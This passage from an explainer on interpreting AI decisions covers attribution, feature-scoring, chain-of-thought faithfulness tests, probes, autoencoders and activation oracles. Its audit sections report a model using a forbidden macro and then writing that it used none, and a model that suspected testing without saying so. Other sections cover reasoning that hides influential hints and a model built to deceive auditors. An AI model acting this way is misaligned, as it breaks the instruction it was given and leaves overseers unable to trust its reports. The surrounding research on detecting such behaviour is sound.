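Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, applied this test to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad data starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, after which another model judged about 45% of its answers misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples and repeated the training with 12 combinations of random starting values and data order:

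- Removing random examples barely changed the rate.
- Removing the most influential examples lowered it to about 40%.
- Removing the least influential examples raised it to almost 55%.

For comparison, they ranked the same examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text. Removing the examples ranked most harmful made no significant difference, and removing the least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%. Influence scores therefore measured something other than how harmful the text looked. However, the most influential examples differed between models, even though all the models they tested became misaligned on the same data. Scores computed on one model worked best for filtering that model's own data.

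Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced the output f in the influence formula with the strength of an internal pattern associated with a trait such as "evil". Filtering training data by these scores changed the trait more than filtering by ordinary influence scores. A cruder version that skips gradients scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for an ordinary influence function. In many settings, the faster approximations did about as well.

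The grammar study by Dai and colleagues is a more demanding test because they retrained models from scratch. They studied how a model learns a grammatical rule from sentences that don't directly illustrate it. For example, a model should prefer "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" to the same sentence with "herself". They trained five models with about 67 million weights on roughly 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, and estimated each sentence's influence on such preferences for 15 grammatical phenomena. After setting aside sentences that directly illustrated a phenomenon, they removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest and retrained with the same starting weights and data order.

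Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy on new sentence pairs more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This happened for every phenomenon in every model, and the median extra drop was about 12 percentage points. Removing sentences chosen by BM25 had less effect than removing the influential ones. The influential sentences were also fairly specific, since removing those for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points but on others by only 0.3. This is strong evidence that influence functions can find groups of sentences that matter, even in networks that violate the formula's assumptions. It doesn't show that any single sentence in a group was necessary, or that the scores ranked the sentences within it correctly.

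### Similar text under the name of attribution

Some developers use the term "training data attribution" for a search that doesn't estimate influence. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, says its Steerling-8B model can trace any output to input words, concepts and training data. To find the training data, the system converts a passage of output into a list of numbers and retrieves the training passages with the most similar lists. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) state that they do not estimate the effect of removing an example, and they call the method "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account".

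A reader who sees only a list of "attributed sources" could easily miss that qualification. If Steerling rated the résumé and listed a forum post about career gaps, the list would show that the post resembled the output. The evidence that such similarity indicates influence is weak, since embedding and gradient methods produced almost unrelated rankings in Schoenegger and Roth's comparison.

### What access each method needs

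All these methods need the candidate training data. What else they need varies widely:

| Method | Other access needed |
|---|---|
| Text or embedding search | The output |
| Influence functions, TrackStar | The final weights |
| TRAK | The final weights, ideally from several trained models |
| TracIn, SOURCE | Checkpoints saved during training |
| MAGIC, AdamW version of path-based influence | The ability to replay the training run, including its settings and the order of examples |
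| Datamodels | Enough computing power to train many models, but only their outputs |

The most accurate methods are mostly available to developers. Quirke and colleagues note that outsiders can use MAGIC and SOURCE only on their own fine-tuning of models such as Llama and Qwen, whose makers publish only the final weights. An employer that fine-tuned Llama on its past hiring decisions could find out which of those decisions lowered the applicant's rating, but not how Llama's original training affected it.

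An outsider who has the training data but not the weights can train a substitute model and use it to compute influence scores. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, this worked reasonably well when the substitute had the same general architecture as the target, even if its size differed. It failed when the architecture differed, even if the researchers trained the substitute to imitate the target's answers. An employer can't use any of these methods on a rented model if the vendor discloses neither the training data nor the architecture.

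## Changing the input to see what the output depends on

Even with only black-box access to a model, an employer can find out what a rating depends on by editing the résumé and running the model again. There are too many possible edits to try them all, so several methods use gradients or a sample of edits to score each input feature (a part of what the model receives, such as a word, a pixel or a field in a form).

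### LIME

LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced, approximates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be accurate near one input. To explain a rating, the software makes many copies of the résumé with random words missing and gets a rating for each. It then fits a weighted sum to these ratings, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. In symbols, it chooses b and c₁, …, c_d to minimize

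Σ π(z) × [f(z) − (b + c₁z₁ + … + c_d z_d)]²,

where the sum runs over the copies, zᵢ is 1 if copy z still contains word i and 0 if it doesn't, f(z) is the model's rating of that copy, and π(z) is the copy's weight. The score of word i is cᵢ. LIME also limits how many words get a score, to keep the explanation short.

*A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a well-known use of LIME on a classifier that told messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 92.4% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on a quirk of the dataset, words in the message headers, such as "Posting", that have nothing to do with religion. The classifier would probably have failed on other texts, but no one could have known this from the accuracy figure alone.

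### SHAP

SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), scores features by their Shapley values. It starts from a baseline, which stands for an applicant about whom the model has no particular information, and fills in the real features one at a time. A feature's score is the average change when it goes in, over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

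Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have their real values and the rest come from the baseline. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Suppose a lender approves a loan if the applicant has a high income or collateral, and this applicant has both. Approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0, and the baseline is an applicant with neither. Adding income first changes the output from 0 to 1, and adding collateral then changes nothing. The reverse happens if collateral is added first. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a score of ½.

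These scores divide the credit among features but don't predict the effect of removing one feature. The same is true of the two copies of a training example, where removing either copy alone would change nothing.

### Integrated gradients

With white-box access, a developer can use gradients instead of editing the input. But a gradient can be zero even for a feature that matters. In the loan example, let x (income) and y (collateral) vary smoothly from 0 to 1, and let the output be x + y − xy, which matches the lender's rule whenever each is 0 or 1. The gradient for income is 1 − y, which is zero for our applicant because y = 1.

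Integrated gradients, the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

In the loan example, the slope for income falls steadily from 1 to 0 along this line, so its average is ½. Collateral also gets ½, and both values match SHAP's.

*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that paths other than the straight line satisfy the same mathematical requirements, except possibly symmetry, which gives equal scores to features with interchangeable roles. The choice of path can change the scores, since a path that raises income first and collateral second would give income the entire score.

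### Baselines and unrealistic inputs

SHAP and integrated gradients both explain the difference between an output and a baseline, so the scores change with the baseline. Suppose the lender's typical applicant has a high income and no collateral. If we use that typical applicant as the baseline, income and collateral both score zero, because the lender would have approved the baseline too. These scores show that the applicant being explained did no better than a typical one. We can also validly use a baseline with neither a high income nor collateral, which helps explain why the applicant did better than someone who has neither.

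For images, the baseline is often all black. By the formula above, integrated gradients then gives every black pixel a score of zero, even if the model recognizes the object by its black parts.

Many of these methods also test inputs that would never occur. SHAP software often fills in missing features from other people's records, so a 22-year-old applicant might get someone else's 30 years of experience. The model was not trained on anyone like this, so its output may show little about how it treats real applicants, but SHAP still uses that output to calculate the scores. LIME has the same problem when it tests résumés with random words removed.

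The alternative is to fill in only values that plausibly go together. But then a feature that the model ignores can get credit. Suppose the model looks only at the applicant's school, and everyone from one postcode went to the same school. SHAP would then give the postcode half the credit, because knowing the postcode is enough to know the school.

### Different scores for the same decision

The loan example is simple enough to calculate all these scores by hand:

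| Method | Income | Collateral |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at the actual input | 0 | 0 |
| LIME, with all four combinations weighted equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, with a quarter of the weight for each feature removed | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| SHAP or integrated gradients, compared with neither feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SHAP or integrated gradients, compared with high income only | 0 | 0 |

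Each of these numbers correctly measures something different about the same rule, but someone who saw only one row could easily misread it. With real inputs, LIME's scores also depend partly on which copies it happens to draw. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this.

A developer can also exploit the unrealistic inputs to deceive an auditor. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that predicted reoffending from race when a record looked real and from an irrelevant feature when the record looked artificial. Because LIME and SHAP mostly tested artificial records, their explanations tended to highlight the irrelevant feature. This trick is harder when the edited inputs are complete and realistic, such as a résumé with the gap filled by an ordinary job.

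### An impossibility theorem

SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete, meaning their scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline's average output. They are also linear, so if a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get by itself. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in *PNAS* in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that scores with these two properties can't reliably show how a model responds to changes in a feature near its actual value.

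An example with a single feature shows why. Suppose two models rate applicants only by years of experience. Both give 2.0 for no experience, the baseline, and 3.0 for this applicant's five years. Any complete method must give experience a score of 1.0 in both models. But a sixth year might raise the rating to 3.2 in one model and lower it to 2.8 in the other, and the applicant can't tell from the score which model rated them.

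The theorem extends this to many features and to any two behaviors that a user might want to tell apart, such as rising and falling. For any score, there is a model of each kind that produces it, because the model's behavior farther away can make up the difference. If a user relies only on the score, then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where specificity and sensitivity are the user's worst-case chances of recognizing the first and second kinds of model. A coin flip gives ½ for each, which already reaches this limit.

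The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- The feature can vary over a range around its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside the part the user is asking about. The proof covers continuous features, but Bilodeau and colleagues say it would also work for discrete ones with more than a few values.
- The model comes from a family flexible enough to combine the behavior in question with straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size normally qualify.

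Because this is a worst-case result, the scores could still work well on the models that developers train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether they do by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used the scores to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but on images no method did much better than guessing.

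The theorem does not apply to some questions. Most attribution methods work on linear models, and plain gradients are reliable for small enough changes. Users can also query the model repeatedly instead of using the scores. To find out whether a sixth year of experience would help, the employer can enter six years instead of five.

### The smallest change that would have altered the decision

Someone with a rejected application may care less about scores than about what would have led to acceptance. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed giving people a counterfactual explanation, such as "with an income of $45,000, you would have got the loan." To find one, software looks for an edited input x′ that minimizes

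λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the desired output, d measures the distance from the real input x, and a large λ forces the output close to y′.

This approach can handle overdetermination. For the applicant with both a high income and collateral, the smallest change that would reverse the approval is removing both, which correctly shows that either was enough.

One decision often has many counterfactual explanations. Suppose a rating of 3 requires any three of six qualifications, and the applicant has one. Any two of the missing five would be enough, so there are ten equally small changes. If the changes differ in kind, which one is smallest depends on how d compares them, for example whether shortening a gap by three months counts as a bigger change than adding a certificate. Some changes are useless to the applicant, such as being five years younger. A company that chooses which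 explanation to disclose can avoid those that would embarrass it, so the applicant may get one that is true of the model but leaves out what they most need to know.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. One of its examples is online recruiting without human intervention. In the résumé case, a rule automatically rejects anyone with a rating below 4, so an applicant in the EU would probably have this right.

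The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the main ruling on what such an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. According to the Austrian court handling the case, the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

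The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Sending her a complex formula or describing every step in detail would not be enough. The explanation must also cover why the real result differed from the one the company gave her. The word "actually" suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation would break the law.

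The judges added that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. This allows counterfactual explanations but doesn't require them, and the ruling doesn't specify which of the many possible changes a company should disclose. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law can't exclude access in every case that involves a trade secret.

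### Deleting a document from the context

In a system that retrieves documents, the input also includes whatever the search tool found. To test whether the note about the applicant's earlier application affected the output, the employer can delete the note and run the model again with the same seed.

With many documents, this takes one run for each. ContextCite, a method that Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, describe, needs fewer. It deletes random sets of sentences from the context and calculates the probability p that the model would still give its original response. It then fits

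log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d,

where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is still there and 0 if not, and wᵢ is the sentence's score. The fitting procedure pushes most scores to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random deletions were enough to find the two main sources among 98 sentences.

Deleting random sets also helps when two documents contain the same fact, because about a quarter of the sets will leave out both.

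Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that caused a statement from sources that support it. If a model misreads a sentence about a career break and writes that the company fired the applicant, no source supports the claim, but deleting the sentence would make the model less likely to write it. A document can also support a statement that the model would have made without it, from what the model learned in training.

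### Citations to sources the model may not have used

Many systems cite the documents they retrieve. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and helped cause it. To look for unfaithful citations, they copied short phrases from a model's answer into other documents and ran the model again. The model, Command R+, cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the answer had already cited it for something else.

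Part of this result didn't hold up. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, point out that a document the answer already cites will probably be cited again, whether or not anyone adds a phrase to it. In their test with a smaller model, such documents were cited again 79% to 90% of the time with the added phrase and 100% of the time without it.

The problem with relevant but uncited documents does occur, though perhaps less often than the 57% suggests. Khan and Bhuyan took four words from the answer, added them to such a document, and counted only citations for the same claim. The citation moved in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and in 3% on a set drawn from the web. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers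 added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, even though the article was still in the context.

They also tested three search agents built by training the same model further with rewards for correct answers. These agents' citations were no more faithful, although the study could have missed differences smaller than about seven percentage points.

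These tests show that a few matching words can get a document cited, but finding out which document, if any, produced the answer requires a deletion test.

### Checking a model's stated reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is a kind of testimony, which researchers usually check with a planted hint:

1. They ask a model a question and record the answer.
2. They ask again with a hint pointing to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D."
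3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint's influence, usually by having another model judge it.

The first three steps give good evidence, but not always proof, that the hint caused the answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that models changed their answers 1% to 5% of the time without a hint, compared with about 10% to 30% of the time with the hints in the study. To reduce coincidences, *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions that the model first answered correctly, with hints that point to wrong answers the model would be unlikely to guess.

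Chua and Evans compared reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length, with ordinary chat models. The table shows how often the reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer:

| Hint | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square marking the answer | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
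| A long argument for the answer | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% |

Another 2025 study, by Chen and colleagues, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Young used the same six types of hint on 12 open-weight models. Their acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relationship to model size. The models acknowledged hints based on unauthorized access to the answers 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged hints claiming that they had given the same answer before only 35.5% of the time.

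These percentages depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its score in the earlier study, perhaps because Young worded the hints more explicitly. The percentages also depend on how the reasoning is judged. Across all models, the average was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged the reasoning and 82.6% with a combination of keyword searches and other models. For one Qwen model, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%.

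Users may also see only the final answer. In a rougher keyword test, the reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time, but the final answer only about 28.6%.

In a hiring system, a misleading cue is more likely to come from a retrieved document than from the user. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models cues about a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or through a tool. Some cues stated the preference directly, and others left the model to infer it from emails or browsing history. When an answer matched the preference, the study checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

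All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the cue came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points, and also when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models that a monitor would review their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. So if the note about the earlier application lowered the applicant's rating, the model might be especially likely to leave the note out of its reasoning.

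### What a missing hint proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests confuse incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. A short text can't describe everything that happens in a large network, so it may leave out a real influence without misrepresenting the rest. When they allowed models more computation when answering, the share that mentioned the hint rose to up to 90% in some settings. They also found that a hint can change the answer by changing the written reasoning, even if that reasoning never mentions the hint.

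This is a good reason not to dismiss a whole explanation for omitting one hint. But the omission may be what matters most to an applicant. If a recruiter's note lowered the rating and the stated reasons mention only the career gap, the applicant can't contest the note, even if the gap also played a part.

The problems also occur without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which edits models' inputs to test their explanations, cites work on models that can answer yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". In such cases, at least one of the two lines of reasoning must be wrong.

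The employer can also test a reason the model does give. If that reason is the career gap, the employer can fill the gap and run the model again with the same seed. A higher rating would support the stated reason. If the rating stays at 2, the employer should next fill the gap and add the missing license together, in case either one alone is enough to keep the rating low.

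## Reading a model's internal states

Editing the résumé can show that the career gap lowered the rating, but not what the model computed to produce it. A developer with white-box access can record the activations from the run that produced the 2 and look for signs that they encode information such as the gap or the applicant's sex. Reading activations without changing them reveals only associations, so it can show that the information was present, but not that the rating depended on it.

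### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

A layer's activations for one token are a list of numbers, often several thousand, with one number per neuron. They are hard to read because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons. With thousands of neurons, there can be far more nearly perpendicular directions than neurons. These directions overlap slightly, but the overlaps cause little confusion as long as few concepts are active at once.

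In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that nobody has established that superposition occurs in large language models. Neurons can also respond to several concepts when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Suppose a tiny hiring model has two neurons, A = q + s and B = q − s, where q measures qualifications and s is 1 for a woman and −1 for a man. The model's rating is (A + B)/2, which equals q.

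| Applicant | A | B | Rating | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, q = 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Man, q = 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −2 |
| Woman, q = 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Man, q = 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | −2 |

Each neuron responds to both qualifications and sex. Someone who looked only at neuron A might conclude that the model favors women, although the ratings are the same for both sexes.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations, like the one for parts of speech in BERT. To build one for sex, a developer runs many résumés through the hiring model, records the activations h for each, and fits

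probability that the applicant is a woman = σ(w·h + b),

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The weights w and the constant b are the only things the probe learns. The developer then tests it on new résumés.

In the two-neuron model, a probe that subtracts B from A identifies every applicant's sex correctly. The rating adds A and B, so s cancels out. A real language model might infer an applicant's sex from a first name because this helps it choose between "he" and "she" later, even if it doesn't use that information when rating the applicant.

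A successful probe therefore shows that sex can be predicted from the activations, but not necessarily that the activations represent sex itself. If most of the women in the probe's training data applied for nursing jobs, the probe may have learned to detect nursing. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, because the model could store it at another layer or in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

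The cancellation also doesn't show that the hiring model is unbiased. An earlier layer might have computed a lower q for women, for example by penalizing career gaps. Ruling that out requires testing how the rating responds to changes, as well as reading this layer.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what the developer thought to look for, and it needs labeled examples. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

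x ≈ x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m.

The directions d₁, …, d_m are the same for every input. The strengths z₁, …, z_m depend on the input, and most of them are zero. The autoencoder computes each strength as a weighted sum of the numbers in x, and replaces negative results with zero. Training adjusts the directions and weights to minimize the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m).

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many directions or large strengths. A larger λ makes the sum shorter but less accurate. Researchers usually fix the length of every direction. Otherwise, the autoencoder could halve all the strengths and double the length of every direction, which would lower the penalty without making the sum simpler. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths.

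For a model with two billion weights, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with 73,728 directions, of which about 80 to 320 were active at a time. Nobody can label that many by hand, so researchers use other language models:

1. Software collects passages in which a direction is strongly active.
2. A language model reads them and proposes a label, such as "gaps in employment".
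3. A language model gets the label and new passages, and predicts where the direction is active. In one version, called fuzzing, the passages have certain words marked, and the model judges whether the direction was active on those words.
4. The label's score measures how well these predictions separate active from inactive cases.

An early application to language models, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), also calculated scores from randomly chosen passages, in case the labels fit only the strongest examples.

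A good score shows that the label predicts when the direction is active. Joshi and colleagues point out that it does not show that the direction has any causal role. If a direction labeled "gaps in employment" is active on the applicant's résumé, the model has probably registered the gap but may not have used it for the rating.

An inactive direction is even weaker evidence, because of a problem called absorption. Barez and colleagues describe a direction for words starting with S that stays inactive on "short" because a more specific direction for that word activates instead. Similarly, the direction for employment gaps might stay inactive on a résumé that mentions maternity leave. The list of directions is also not unique. Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their directions, although common and clear-cut ones tend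 to recur.

### Controls with random networks

If label scores measure what a model has learned, they should be much lower for a model with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They replaced the weights with random numbers, fitted autoencoders to the resulting activations and scored 100 directions from each. In many settings, the scores were similar to those for the trained models. The gap was larger in the smallest models than in the largest.

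A random network can produce good labels because it still responds consistently to its input. If the word "hospital" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, some direction may reliably respond to it, and the label "the word hospital" will then score well. When Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random list every time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores had missed. In trained models, directions in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, whereas in random models they mostly responded to one word or a few. They therefore conclude only that a high average score can't prove that autoencoders have learned something from trained models, not that autoencoders learn nothing from them.

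Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder. In three baselines, they fixed its directions at random, kept the directions close to random starting values, or fixed the weights that determine when each direction is active. The baselines came close to fully trained autoencoders on label scores (0.87 against 0.90) and on identifying concepts from a few directions (0.69 against 0.72), and matched them on targeted edits to what the model treats as true (0.73 against 0.72).

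The second baseline is only partly random. Its directions could turn up to 37 degrees from where they started, which is enough in a space with thousands of dimensions to pick up a good deal of real structure. The metrics are still flawed, though, because they are supposed to reward an autoencoder for finding the right directions.

In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find the right directions by generating artificial activations from 3,200 known ones. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were much more common than others. All four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. They found mostly the common ones. If real models are similar, an autoencoder might find a direction for career gaps but miss one for gaps spent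 caring for a parent, which could be the one that matters for this applicant.

### Autoencoders against simple probes

Researchers can detect a concept by training a classifier on a few of an autoencoder's directions instead of on the raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared such classifiers with ordinary probes and other simple methods on a large collection of datasets. It tested them under difficult conditions where autoencoders seemed most likely to help, such as on data that differed from the training examples. The advantages reported in earlier work disappeared against stronger baselines, as did some that the study itself had found at first. Newer autoencoder designs did slightly better than older ones under standard conditions.

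The study also cites work in which a modified autoencoder method beat probes on safety-related datasets, although those probes used only a single token. A probe is therefore the better first choice for a concept known in advance, such as the applicant's sex, and Barez and colleagues give similar advice. Autoencoders are more useful when the developer doesn't know what to look for.

### Describing activations in words

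A natural-language autoencoder replaces the list of directions with a written description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation h and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce h. Training minimizes the average of

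‖h − ĥ‖²,

where ĥ is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns from its errors directly. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they led to accurate reconstructions. The finished systems accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

This objective doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. To make the text readable, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They had given Claude pieces of text and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer therefore began by imitating plausible guesses, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduced unknown biases.

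They checked the descriptions in several ways:

- They paraphrased descriptions, shuffled them or translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the information was mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words, not in a hidden code.
- They compared claims about the input with the input itself. Many claims were false, and further training did not reduce the rate. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentioned.
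- They deleted individual claims. Removing true ones hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify a single claim.
- They compared descriptions of neighboring tokens, and found that claims which recurred were more likely to be true.

The claims in these tests were about the input text, so anyone could check them by reading it. Nobody can check a claim about the model's thinking this way. For example, a description of the résumé run might include "doubts about the applicant's reliability". That claim would be more credible if it recurred across many tokens, but it could still be a guess prompted by the career gap.

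### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by training a copy of the model further on about a million examples. A user's question comes after a row of placeholder tokens, and the software adds an activation v from the original model to the copy's own activation h at each placeholder:

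h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖.

This keeps the direction of v but gives it the same length as h, so activations from different sources have a similar effect. Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle to answer questions about a model's instructions, to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and to predict the words before or after the activations. They then tested it on models trained to conceal information, such as one that assumed its user's gender and denied knowing it.

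A correct answer shows that the oracle could infer it from the activations and its own general knowledge. The oracle may have reconstructed part of the input and reasoned from that. If someone asks whether the hiring model regards the applicant as unreliable, the oracle might recover the words "career break" and answer yes because employers often see a career break as a sign of unreliability. Barez and colleagues cite a study which found that standard tests of such tools can be passed without access to the original model's internals.

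A question can also prompt the oracle to invent an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked their own oracle about a response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, it gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. They also found that rewording a question could shift scores by about 10%. An unprompted description has an advantage here because no question suggests what to look for.

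*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports that better training data reduced invented and vague answers but did not eliminate them. It recommends asking the same question several times. On a task of naming a secret word, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left an answer in only 19.4% of cases. Repeating the question also can't expose an error that the oracle makes every time.

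Some failures are easier to fix. On a test for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, an oracle did no better than chance because it nearly always answered "No". Its probabilities still distinguished the cases well, giving a random positive case a higher probability of "Yes" than a random negative case 83% of the time. But oracles trained for specific tasks consistently failed to beat simple probes.

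### Use in pre-release audits

Defenders of these tools value them mainly as a source of hypotheses that other methods can test. Anthropic used natural-language autoencoders in this way before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language, and once replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The autoencoders' descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

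Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and then found such examples in the data. This discovery is better evidence than the descriptions alone because it doesn't depend on their being accurate. Retraining without those examples would directly test whether they caused the behavior.

In another case, the auditors rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. A separate analysis, which used gradients to estimate how internal features affected the answer, also suggested this.

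The tools can also pick up things a model doesn't write down. During its audit, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then added a line to its code stating that it had used none. It didn't explain why in its written output, but the tools' descriptions of its internal states referred to misleading a grader.

A larger study looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. Descriptions of its internal states mentioned this in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The same measure flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. The rate fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. This is good evidence that the descriptions track something real, but they can't show how strongly the model suspected a test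 or whether the suspicion changed its answers.

These successes came from the developer's own audits, and tools for reading activations don't always add to what transcripts show. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which AI agents tried to predict how a model would behave if its input changed. Agents with these tools did no better than agents with only the transcripts.

### Models with named concepts built in

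Instead of searching a finished model for concepts, a developer can build a model that has to use them. In a concept bottleneck model, the network first computes how strongly each of a set of named concepts applies, and then calculates its output from those values. Guide Labs applied a version of this idea to Steerling-8B, the model whose search for similar training text is also called attribution. Madsen and colleagues placed a layer with more than 33,000 concepts just before the output. The network's score for a possible next token y is then an exact sum, which can be written as

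score(y) = Σₖ aₖ(eₖ·W_y) + r·W_y.

Here aₖ is the strength of concept k, eₖ is its direction, and W_y is the set of output weights for token y. The remainder r is whatever the named concepts don't cover. Software turns the scores into probabilities, and higher scores give higher probabilities.

Suppose such a model rated the applicant, and these were the contributions to the scores for "2" and "3":

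| Part | Score for "2" | Score for "3" |
|---|---|---|
| Employment gap | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Nursing | 0.2 | 0.6 |
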